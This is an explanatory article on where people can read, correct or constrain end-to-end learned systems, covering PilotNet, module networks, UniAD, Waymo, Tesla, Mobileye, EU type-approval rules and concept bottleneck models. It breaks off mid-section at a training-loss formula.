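# Human intervention and feedback points in end-to-end learned systems

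## How end-to-end training works and why its inner stages are hard to read or correct

An end-to-end learned system, usually a neural network, turns raw input into a final output and learns every step in between from examples. The input may be a camera image, and the output a steering command, a diagnosis or a robot's next movement. End-to-end training adjusts all parts of the system together, using a single measure of how wrong the final output was. In a modular system, the older alternative, designers build the stages separately and define what each stage's output means. In a car, one module might report where the other vehicles are and another where the lane markings run. A planner then chooses the trajectory, meaning the car's path and speed. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) described the leading driving systems of its day as modular and end-to-end driving as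 the newer alternative.

If a modular car brakes on an empty road, an engineer can check its list of detected vehicles for one that was never there. An end-to-end network also passes numbers from stage to stage, but nothing in its training makes those numbers meaningful to people. Designers who want both joint training and human control have to add an intervention point, a place in the system or its training where a person can read, correct, teach or limit it.

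### A network that steers from camera images

The chipmaker NVIDIA's steering system, later named PilotNet, is a good worked example because it is small. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues trained it on about 72 hours of human driving (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Each training example pairs one frame from a front-facing camera with the driver's steering at that moment. The system outputs one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so driving straight gives zero.

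The network has nine layers between the image and the output. One applies a fixed normalisation to the image. Each of the others takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable multipliers called weights, and passes a new list, called an intermediate representation, to the next layer. The network has about 250,000 adjustable numbers in all, and its steering output is useless before training.

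Training uses a measure of the network's error, called the loss. Suppose the driver steered at 0.02 (a curve with a 50-metre radius) and the network outputs 0.05. The error is 0.03, which squared is 0.0009. NVIDIA's loss is the average of these squares over the training images. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. The backpropagation algorithm computes the slopes layer by layer, starting from the output, so one steering error can adjust weights eight layers away.

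On a typical trip from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, the trained network steered the car about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway with no human intervention. The designers had intended the five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, to pick out road features and the last three layers to control the steering, but they acknowledged that end-to-end training left no clear division between the two jobs.

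### The case for joint training

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that a module that finds lane markings optimises a criterion people chose because it is easy to interpret, and that this does not guarantee the best driving. Joint training tunes every stage to the final task, so they did not regard the missing boundary between stages as a defect.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) argues that a hand-designed interface between stages passes on only the information its designer thought of and drops the rest, including information that a later stage needs. Its examples are a bridge whose surface has been patched repeatedly and a road under snow. A lane-line detector has little to output where no lane lines are visible, but PilotNet could use the boundary between grass and pavement, or the lower parts of parked cars.

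Early versions of PilotNet steered about 10 km on a highway between takeovers, when a person takes control of a running car or robot. The best version in 2020 averaged about 500 km with one camera and no map. This shows that joint training can work well, but not that it beats a modular design, since NVIDIA compared PilotNet with its own earlier versions, and data, labels and image processing had all improved between them. The group expected a trade-off, writing that "high performance inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability," though whether it is inevitable is disputed.

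### Why the inner numbers need not mean anything

A short piece of algebra shows where the difficulty comes from. Cut a network at any layer. Call everything before the cut h and everything after it g, so that the output for an input x is

y = g(h(x)).

We can apply any reversible transformation R to the numbers at the cut without changing the output for any input, if we also adjust g to undo it. Replacing h with Rh and g with g∘R⁻¹ gives the output g(R⁻¹(R h(x))), which equals g(h(x)). The loss is also unchanged, because it depends only on the outputs.

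Suppose h outputs two numbers, the distance to the car ahead and the speed of one's own car, and g applies the weights (2, −1) to them and adds the results to get an acceleration signal. At a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the signal is 2 × 30 − 20 = 40. The matrix R = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference, so (30, 20) becomes (50, 10). If the weights are changed to (0.5, 1.5) to undo R, the signal is still 0.5 × 50 + 1.5 × 10 = 40. The two networks give the same output for every input, but neither number in the recoded network is a distance or a speed, and the first adds metres to metres per second, which is not a quantity any driver uses.

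This argument holds only if the layers on both sides of the cut can absorb R into their weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that two adjacent linear layers can absorb any invertible matrix. But many networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Mixing two units before a ReLU generally changes the result, and the only exact symmetries the survey lists for such layers are reordering the units and scaling each one up or down.

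That restriction helps less than it seems to. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and more units than the task needs. The spare units can duplicate existing features or add new ones that cancel out or go unused. As a result, two ReLU networks can compute exactly the same function even though their internal patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. In transformers, the networks behind language models, whole layers can be recoded. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that, once the normalisation layers have a suitable form, the signal between a transformer's blocks can be transformed by any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) without changing the result. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that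 the nonlinearity doesn't prevent this because each block's input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinear step and its output weights restore it afterwards. According to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), the values that attention passes on can undergo any invertible change of basis, as long as the next projection undoes it.

There is no reason to expect gradient training to prefer a readable code over a rotated version of it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that with the usual random starting weights, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, training is as likely to follow a given path in rotated coordinates as in the original ones. This does not extend to arbitrary linear changes, but the sum-and-difference matrix above is orthogonal apart from a stretch by √2.

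The numbers inside an end-to-end network can still be meaningful, though training doesn't guarantee it. The first two layers of NVIDIA's network clearly responded to the outlines of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled any outlines. Theiss and colleagues also find that choosing the solution with the smallest weights can, under certain conditions, single out one inner geometry. But that geometry weights features by how much they contribute to the output, and a feature that contributes a lot may not match any concept people have a name for.

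### What this does to explanation, diagnosis and repair

Suppose the vision stage of the toy network overestimates the distance by 10 metres. In the readable code, one number is wrong, 40 instead of 30, and an engineer can find the error with a tape measure. In the recoded network, the same error changes (50, 10) to (60, 20). Both numbers are wrong, and neither corresponds to a quantity the engineer could measure to check it.

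Recoding also makes the network harder to correct. An override replaces a value inside a running system with one that a person has chosen. If the true distance is 10 metres, a person can override the readable code from (30, 20) to (10, 20), and the output falls from 40 to 0. The same correction in the recoded network requires changing both numbers together, from (50, 10) to (30, −10). Someone who changes only the first, from 50 to 30, sets the distance to 20 metres and the speed to 10, and the output is 30. Replacing a whole stage with a better distance estimator fails for a related reason, because the weights in g are set for sums and differences.

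An explanation of a system's output is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, whether or not the system was right about the world. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) partly achieves this for PilotNet. It combines the activity of the network's layers into a map of the image regions that mattered most, then tests the map by shifting pixels. Across 200 images, shifting only the highlighted pixels sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background changed it much less. This is causal evidence about which parts of the image the steering depended on, but it doesn't show what the network computed from those pixels, such as whether it treated a construction vehicle at the roadside as an obstacle or as the edge of the road.

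PilotNet later ran into all three difficulties. In mid-2019 its scores in NVIDIA's simulator kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator shifted recorded camera images sideways to imitate a car that had drifted, treating the world as flat, which distorted anything that stood upright. The training data contained the same distortions, and the network had learned to steer by them. The clue came by accident rather than from inspecting the inner layers. Networks trained only to stay in lane performed perfect lane changes in the simulator, because the human driver had changed lanes at those points in the recording.

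The engineers then tested the networks' behaviour by driving the same parkway once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and replaying both recordings. A sound network should hold the same position in both, while one that relied on the distortions would drift towards the human's side. On a scale where 0 percent means no such drift and 100 percent means copying the human's position, networks often scored above 50 percent. The engineers changed the training labels from the path the human drove to the lane centre as people had marked it, and scores fell below 5 percent. Bojarski and colleagues thus found and fixed the fault without directly correcting an inner stage.

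### Named parts do not settle the matter

One way to make the inner stages easier to read and correct is to build the network from named parts, as neural module networks do. They translate a sentence into a small program whose steps are learned modules. For "All the dogs are black", *find* should locate the dogs in an image, *filter* should keep the black ones, and *count* should count both the dogs and the black dogs so that a last step can compare the two numbers. Researchers usually train all the modules together on the final answer.

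Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the modules compute what their names describe. For 536 image questions, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The modules were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a module selects mostly correct boxes and misses few. The highest possible score was 0.89 because of limits in the underlying object detector. The network with the most flexible counting module answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, but its modules scored 0.11, even though the researchers had given it the correct program for every sentence. In the dog example, *find* did the filtering meant for *filter*. Elsewhere, *find* produced meaningless values for most boxes, yet *count* still returned the right number because it could use the image directly.

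The researchers then gave *count* no access to image features, hid the surrounding words from each module, and trained *find* and *filter* beforehand on labelled boxes. That last step is intermediate supervision, an extra training loss that trains an intermediate representation to match labels people supplied. The module score rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7 percent.

A *find* module can get a low F1 score because it looks for safety pins but misses them, or because it does some other job, and scores for rare objects were very low. Still, the module score quadrupled while accuracy barely changed, which is hard to explain if the original modules had merely been doing their named jobs badly. Someone reading the original program would have come away with a plausible but wrong account of what the system computed.

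### Two early arguments against joint training

Around the time of the first PilotNet, some researchers argued against joint training for other reasons. They thought it would need too much data or would fail to train at all. These two arguments have held up differently since then.

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), from the driving-systems maker Mobileye, argues that validating the safety of an end-to-end system takes on the order of 1/ε examples, where ε is the highest acceptable probability of failure per example. If a car's true failure rate is 2ε, a tester expects to see about 1/(2ε) examples before the first failure. With far fewer examples, the tester cannot tell that car from one that meets the limit. Training the system probably takes many more examples than validating it.

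A modular system can require far less test data if an accident requires several failures at once. Suppose an accident happens only when the detector misses a vehicle and that vehicle is in a dangerous position. The probability of both is at most the product of their separate probabilities, provided the detector is no worse on dangerous vehicles than on vehicles in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this condition reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. More generally, they assume that earlier failures raise the probability of the next one by at most a factor c. For T stages with failure probabilities p₁ to p_T, the joint probability is then at most c^T × p₁ × … × p_T. With three stages at one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples without a failure would support that bound at 95 percent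 confidence, whereas direct testing would need around 10¹⁸.

The argument depends on the value of c. If heavy rain blinds a camera and a radar together, so that one always fails when the other does, c for that pair is a million and the second sensor adds nothing. The failure rate of the whole car also includes failures that occur while every module works properly. The paper compares these to a sudden tyre explosion and assumes their rate is close to zero. But they also include hazards that no designer thought to build a module for, and measuring how often those occur again takes 1/ε examples.

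Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, noted that nothing enforces the role a designer intends for a module, and showed that modules can ruin each other's training. His basic module copies one of ten symbols through a bottleneck of four units, a trivial task with 94 weights. Each further module stacked on top multiplied the training effort by about ten, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not finished after a billion gradient computations. He also stacked the modules on a standard recogniser of handwritten digits, which scored about 99.3 percent alone. With two added modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, learning failed entirely. In a small planning game, training a world model and an action chooser together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs, while training either one separately worked without trouble.

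Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, found a similar failure and a way to fix it. They trained a network to take a set of pictures, each showing a sloping line, and output whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Joint training worked with one or two pictures but failed with three or more. The same architecture learned quickly when they added a loss on the slope in each picture. They traced the failure to gradients that carried almost no information about the slopes.

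Later practice has gone against the forecast but has not overturned the experiments. Glasmachers called his tasks "somewhat contrived" and left open whether real systems would ever hit the limit. By 2020 PilotNet used a residual architecture, in which shortcut connections carry signals around groups of layers, and NVIDIA trained it jointly from scratch in about two weeks. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) themselves noted in *Autonomous decisions* that ChatGPT had drawn attention for its end-to-end design. The validation arithmetic is unaffected, because better training does not change how many examples it takes to observe a rare event. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) held that an end-to-end approach is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-driving. Their company, Mobileye, has since moved towards a middle position,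 and its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built components.

### Where a person can intervene

Such blends are possible because people can intervene at several points in a jointly trained system. PilotNet by itself eventually involved intervention at most of them.

- At the input, a person can give a command. PilotNet gained control inputs for manoeuvres such as changing lanes or taking an exit. In a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and text instructions into robot or vehicle actions, the command can be an ordinary sentence.
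- At an inner layer, designers can attach intermediate supervision, as Waymo does to keep a readable scene description in its driving networks. They can also build a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which the prediction must pass.
- In the training signal, people can change the labels, as NVIDIA did with lane centres, or supply corrections. They can judge only the final answer, which is outcome supervision, or each step towards it, which is process supervision.
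- While the system runs, a person can override an inner value or take over altogether, and engineers can install rules that limit what the system may do.
- At the output, designers can choose a form that other systems and people can check. PilotNet at first produced only a steering value. It later produced seven candidate trajectories, from which a separate navigation system chose, along with lane boundaries that other companies' planners could use.

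Making an inner layer readable can make the output worse. If the toy network's two units are forced to represent distance and speed, a person can read and override them, but the layer has no unit left to represent whether the road is wet. The output then gets worse if braking depends on wetness. Because training rewards better output, the distance unit may come to read slightly low on wet roads. This is leakage, in which a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Designers may also add a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the readable layer. The output can then improve, but the readable numbers explain less of it.

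In every design that follows, a constraint that gives an inner stage meaning can also discard information the task needs. Subramanian and colleagues measured both effects in a second experiment, on questions about written passages. One version of their network had a module that could skip the named steps and pick an answer directly from the text. Removing that module lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8, but it also reduced the remaining modules' error, measured against their intended outputs, from 9.5 to 6.9. In a version trained with example programs, however, labels for some of the intermediate outputs cut the module error from 11.2 to 6.5 while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

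## Driving networks that keep a readable scene description: Waymo and UniAD

Many driving networks now use intermediate supervision to produce a description of the scene as well as a trajectory. The description includes the vehicles, the lanes and a forecast of where each road user will go, which people can compare with the real road. But the stages of the network can pass each other embeddings instead of these readable outputs. Embeddings are learned intermediate representations with no fixed meaning, and training can send gradients from the planner's error back through them.

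Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car. The perception stage represents her as a few hundred numbers. A small extra layer decodes them into a readable description, such as "cyclist, 14 metres ahead, 4 metres per second", and a loss on labelled cyclists trains that layer and the perception stage together. The planner receives the few hundred numbers, which may also encode details the description has no field for, such as that she is looking over her shoulder.

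PilotNet began without a readable scene description, but a network that has one can still count as end-to-end. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as end-to-end if the planning objective ties its parts together, regardless of how much intermediate structure it has.

### UniAD, stage by stage

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), which researchers still use as a baseline for later planners. UniAD converts images from cameras around the car into a bird's-eye-view grid, a top-down map of the surroundings in which each cell holds a list of learned numbers. Four perception and prediction modules and a planner use this grid.

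The modules pass information to each other through queries, which are lists of numbers that each represent one thing, such as a vehicle or a lane divider. A query gathers information through attention, which averages other lists of numbers and gives more weight to the relevant ones. Hu and colleagues preferred queries to the usual bounding boxes because a query can draw on information from a wider area, which reduces the effect of an early detection error.

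The tracking module creates a query for each road user that appears and carries it from frame to frame until the road user is gone. Another query represents the car itself. The mapping module has queries for lanes, dividers and crossings, and marks the drivable area.

The motion module takes both sets of queries and forecasts several possible paths for every road user at once, including the car. Its forecasts start from detected positions, which are slightly wrong, so matching the true path from there can require impossible swerves. Hu and colleagues therefore smoothed the target paths during training to make them physically feasible. The occupancy module then predicts which patches of ground will be occupied at each future moment, and by which road user.

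The planner combines the car's own query with one of three commands (turn left, turn right or keep forward), attends to the bird's-eye-view grid, and decodes a series of future positions, τ̂. In the running system, one more step replaces τ̂ with the trajectory τ that has the lowest cost:

f(τ) = λ_coord ‖τ − τ̂‖₂ + λ_obs Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ).

The first term keeps the trajectory close to the original plan. The second pushes it away from Ôₜ, the patches that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied at time t. Each occupied patch near the planned position adds to D, and the amount falls with distance along a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 1 metre, a patch half a metre away adds 0.35 and one two metres away adds 0.05. The two λs weight the terms.

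Glasmachers found that jointly trained modules can ruin each other's training. Hu and colleagues trained UniAD's tracking and mapping modules for six passes through the data and then all the modules together for 20, which they found more stable than training everything together from the start.

### Whether the intermediate tasks improve the plan

Hu and colleagues removed modules and tested the resulting plans on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The distance column gives the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's.

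| Network | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks as separate branches on shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion feeding the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All four modules feeding the planner | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The network in the second row trained on all the tasks, yet its plans were worse than those of the planner alone. Labels for the intermediate tasks helped only when the modules fed into the planner. The large fall in collisions in the last row has two possible causes: the occupancy forecast enriches the learned representation, and it makes the final avoidance step possible. In a separate comparison, that step cut collisions one second ahead from 0.30 to 0.13 percent, but moved the plan further from the human path, from 0.44 to 0.54 metres.

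UniAD's readable outputs are decent but not the best available. The system marked lanes more accurately than the earlier BEVFormer (overlap scores of 31.3 and 23.9) but marked the drivable area less accurately (69.1 and 77.5). Hu and colleagues accept this because they designed perception to serve planning. A person who inspects UniAD's map therefore sees a somewhat worse one than a specialised mapping system could produce.

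The larger problem with these results is that they come from an open-loop test, in which the recording plays on whatever the network outputs, so a bad plan never leads the car into a worse position. Guan and colleagues warn that such tests often fail to measure whether a system can recover from its own mistakes. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plans and has to deal with the results. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, list UniAD as successfully completing 16.36 percent of the routes in one such test, Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Although the ablations are good evidence that linked intermediate tasks improve predicted paths, they are weak evidence about driving.

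### What newer planners have changed

Some of UniAD's successors mainly made it faster. VAD replaced its dense maps with vectors for lanes and road users, and SparseDrive represents the scene as a sparse set of individual objects (*Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Others changed how the planner relates to the readable outputs, which matters more for inspecting or correcting the system.

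In UniAD, the tracking and mapping modules come before the planner. PARA-Drive runs the tasks in parallel, so the object list and the plan are both computed from the bird's-eye-view grid, and neither is an input to the other. World4Drive goes further and learns to plan without perception labels. *MOJITO* (2026) argues that the one-way flow from perception to planning limits how far the two can inform each other, and proposes a single unified model.

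Holtz and colleagues, who built on PARA-Drive, kept object detection and dropped the other readable tasks. In early closed-loop tests, those tasks slowed the system considerably and brought no demonstrable improvement. In a parallel design the planner never receives the queries those tasks produce, so this result doesn't contradict UniAD's ablations. But a designer who wants a readable map may have to justify it on grounds other than driving performance.

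### What Waymo writes out, and why

Waymo runs a commercial robotaxi service. Its December 2025 blog post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes the Waymo Foundation Model, the basis of its driving software. The model has three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data over time for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that need more interpretation. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead, it can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates trajectories.

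The parts of Waymo's driving network pass embeddings between them, and gradients flow back through all of them in training. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained why in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He argued that no list of variables is enough for good driving because "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

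The model also outputs objects, their semantic attributes and the elements of the road network as structured data. Waymo describes three uses for this data. In the car, it helps a separate validation layer check proposed trajectories. In simulation, it gives engineers a compact world that they can run at large scale. In evaluation, it supplies signals for an automated critic and for reinforcement learning, in which the driving model learns from rewards and penalties. All three uses need quantities with fixed meanings. For example, to test whether a trajectory passes within a metre of a pedestrian, a program needs the pedestrian's position, which it can't read directly from a raw embedding.

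People can also intervene in the simulator. Engineers can take a recorded scene, change the weather or time of day with a text prompt, and set what the other road users and traffic lights do. Generative models then produce matching camera and lidar data. This lets engineers test how the car would have handled the same junction in rain by changing the scene in terms they understand, rather than editing an embedding.

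### Whether the planner can ignore the readable output

In both systems, the planner can largely bypass the readable scene description. UniAD's planner works from a query and also attends directly to the bird's-eye-view grid, so it can use information that isn't in the detected objects and lanes. Hu and colleagues report that adding this direct attention reduced collisions at one second ahead from 0.56 to 0.35 percent. They also present cases in which the tracker missed an object entirely and the planned trajectory was still reasonable. This is good for passengers, but an engineer reading the object list would have no explanation for why the car went around something that wasn't on it.

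The avoidance step is an exception because it uses the readable occupancy map directly. The formula implies that an override there would work only for adding obstacles. If a person marked an empty patch near the path as occupied, the trajectory would move away from it. Erasing a phantom obstacle would stop the avoidance step from shifting the trajectory away from it, but τ̂ would stay the same, and the network may already have planned to brake for the phantom.

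Waymo's post describes its structured data as "additional" to the embeddings but doesn't report how much the trajectory depends on it. To measure this, engineers would have to change or delete an object in the structured data, leave the embeddings unchanged, and check whether the trajectory changes. If the trajectory stays the same, a pedestrian on the display is no evidence that the car slowed for that pedestrian.

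A readable scene description can help check a planner even if the planner ignores it. Waymo's validation layer needs the pedestrian's correct position, whether or not the planner used it. But the description and the planner can fail together. If the sensor encoder misses a pedestrian, he may be missing from both the object list and the embedding, and a check that relied on the list alone would approve a trajectory straight through him. This is the correlated failure that weakened Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for modules.

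### Tesla's case against explicit interfaces

Tesla's cars run on a single network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in a conference talk that the company's earlier modular system had been much easier to debug (Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*). He gave two main reasons for abandoning it.

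Human values are hard to write as code. When a large puddle covers the lane, the car can drive through it or move briefly into the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to score each option, and the right scores change with visibility and traffic. Braking can also be too early or too late, depending on the situation. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy calls these choices "mini-trolley problems" and says that a network trained on human driving learns the values behind them.

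Elluswamy's other reason is that the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information. If a detector can't distinguish a box from a plastic bag on the road, it has to pass that uncertainty on, and he considers it very hard to do this through a whole modular system. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he objected to "artificial bottlenecks" and said the ceiling of modular systems is "quite low".

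Tesla's network nevertheless produces readable outputs on request, including objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and answers in plain language. In 2025 Elluswamy called these outputs auxiliary and said that only the control actions matter in the car, though training on the other outputs can help the network get those actions right. In 2026 he likened them to reasoning traces. If a car parks too close to another, for example, engineers can check whether the network got the geometry wrong. That diagnosis is sound only if the same error caused both the bad geometry and the bad parking. Elluswamy offers no evidence of this in either talk, and he doesn't compare the network with an otherwise equal one that has an explicit interface. His case rests on video examples and Tesla's own safety statistics.

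### Replies from Mobileye and Waymo

Mobileye's leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, take the argument from values and draw the opposite conclusion. On a street lined with parked cars, a car should drive slowly enough to protect a child who might run out, but not so slowly that it becomes useless. They argued in 2023 that how a car makes this tradeoff must be transparent, so that society can influence it through regulation. A preference that a network has learned from human drivers is not open to that kind of public decision. Human drivers also set bad examples. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz noted in 2024 that Tesla had to remove rolling stops at stop signs from its training data. Tesla therefore codified a value by selecting data instead of writing driving code, and the two men suspect that mistakes are harder to find in the data selection.

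They also defend the readable scene description, which they call the sensing state, as a way to train with less data. A car rarely encounters a tractor in its path, but it passes many on the shoulder. A network that has to label every vehicle the car passes can learn about tractors from the ones that don't affect its steering. Elluswamy concedes much of this in his remark about auxiliary outputs.

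The argument Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz make about rare failures is more speculative. Suppose a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, faces 1,000 kinds of rare failure, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour. The fleet then has about one failure a day. Making failures ten times rarer means eliminating 900 of the kinds, which they estimate would take around three years even if every fix worked the first time. That estimate assumes a new kind turns up every day, but discoveries slow down as fewer kinds remain, so with the other assumptions unchanged it would take more than six years. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether real failures follow this pattern.

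Waymo, like Tesla, rejects the industry's early collections of specialised models. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, it calls them "modular spaghetti" and favours fewer, larger models. It stops short of a single network that runs straight from pixels to steering, because such a network's decisions are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His claim deserves some weight because Waymo has driven further without a human at the wheel than almost anyone, but the company gave no figures for the systems it had tried.

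Separate parts make testing easier, because engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the sensor encoder found all of it. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) write that fixed interfaces also let engineers update one module without establishing the safety of the whole system again. They add that this approach reaches its limits as perception, prediction and planning come to depend on each other. Waymo's embeddings also make the approach harder to apply, because a test of the object list covers only the readable part of the encoder's output, and retraining can change the rest.

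Waymo and Tesla both train their networks end to end, and both can produce a readable scene description, so their approaches are closer than their rhetoric suggests. As Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." The companies disagree mainly about whether anything in the car should have to rely on the scene description.

Each company also has a financial interest in the answer. Tesla sells cars with cameras and no lidar, and Elluswamy told his 2026 audience that they should definitely buy one. Mobileye supplies driving systems to carmakers. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt favour a company with a long head start. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and the British startup Wayve play down the modular parts of their systems because investors fund radically new approaches.

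### When a narrower interface drives better

Holtz and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, tested whether a planner benefits from receiving the full bird's-eye-view grid. At first, the planner could attend to all 10,000 cells of the 100 × 100 grid. They then hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side and merged neighbouring cells into patches, compressing the numbers in each patch to reduce the total information. They measured the planner's success rate on Bench2Drive and its average distance from the expert's path in recorded data.

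| Cells or patches available to the planner | Success rate | Distance from expert path |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36.36% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 41.97% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48.18% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 57.43% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 40.91% | 1.73 m |

Success rose by 21 percentage points as the interface shrank from 10,000 cells to 375 patches, then collapsed at 240. The open-loop distance barely reflected the improvement. Holtz and colleagues think the full grid let the planner memorise landmarks that happened to coincide with certain actions in training. Their attention maps fit this explanation. With the full grid, attention spiked at distant and irrelevant cells, and in one case almost none went to oncoming traffic. Hiding the outer cells from an already trained planner raised success to 41.37 percent, which also suggests that those cells had been hurting its performance.

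With more training data and a different type of planner, their final system, BevAD, reached 72.73 percent. BevAD learned from a different expert driver than UniAD, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about any single design choice. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving data, the benefit of merging cells was much smaller, at 1.0 point on a score of 86.6. Holtz and colleagues also caution that their compression may not suit motorways, where a car has to see far ahead.

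These results weaken the claim that an interface that loses information must make driving worse. They do not show that a readable interface would help, because the 375 patches are unlabelled embeddings. A list of objects and lanes also loses information, but people decided what to leave out of it, whereas the network learned how to compress the patches during training.

### How European type approval judges such systems

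A carmaker does not have to settle this argument before selling a driverless vehicle in the European Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Its assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary situations, critical ones involve rare conditions such as low sun glaring into a camera, and failure scenarios begin with a broken component. The overall risk must be no greater than with a comparable manually driven vehicle.

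Manufacturers must also document their safety case and outline the software architecture, for instance in a block diagram. A block diagram of UniAD would show its five modules and the connections between them, but not what information the queries contain.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed scenarios for automated parking. In one, testers place an object on the car's intended path, behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system is designed to detect. The car must stop before it and drive on once the path is clear. Any internal signal may trigger the stop. The amendment also lifts the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type, starting with parking systems.

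Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, reads the 2022 regulation as a response to opacity. Regulators cannot fully inspect these systems, so they test overall behaviour instead of how individual components work. The same tests apply to a network like Tesla's and one like Waymo's, and they don't depend on a readable layer being faithful. But a planner that brakes at a memorised landmark would pass a scenario staged beside that landmark. Eriksson finds that type approval never resolves such uncertainties but defers them to road testing and to monitoring after the vehicles are on sale, which in his view makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

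## Concept bottleneck models: knee X-rays and bird photographs

UniAD's planner can steer around an object that its tracker missed, because it also has direct access to the bird's-eye-view grid. A concept bottleneck removes this kind of direct access, so the final answer depends only on the named concepts. Engineers have put concept bottlenecks into a self-driving car and a language model, but most of the evidence about them comes from image classification.

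*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents networks that grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify birds in photographs. Concept bottlenecks were an older idea, but end-to-end networks had become more accurate than the earlier versions. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur. She can override the network's value for the bone spur and see whether the grade changes.

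### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept. The first stage, g, predicts the concepts from an image x, and the second stage, f, predicts the answer from those concepts, so the output is f(g(x)). Each training image needs a label for the answer, y, and one for every concept, c₁, c₂ and so on. After training, the network needs only the image.

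Joint training adjusts both stages together to minimise this loss, summed over the training images:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

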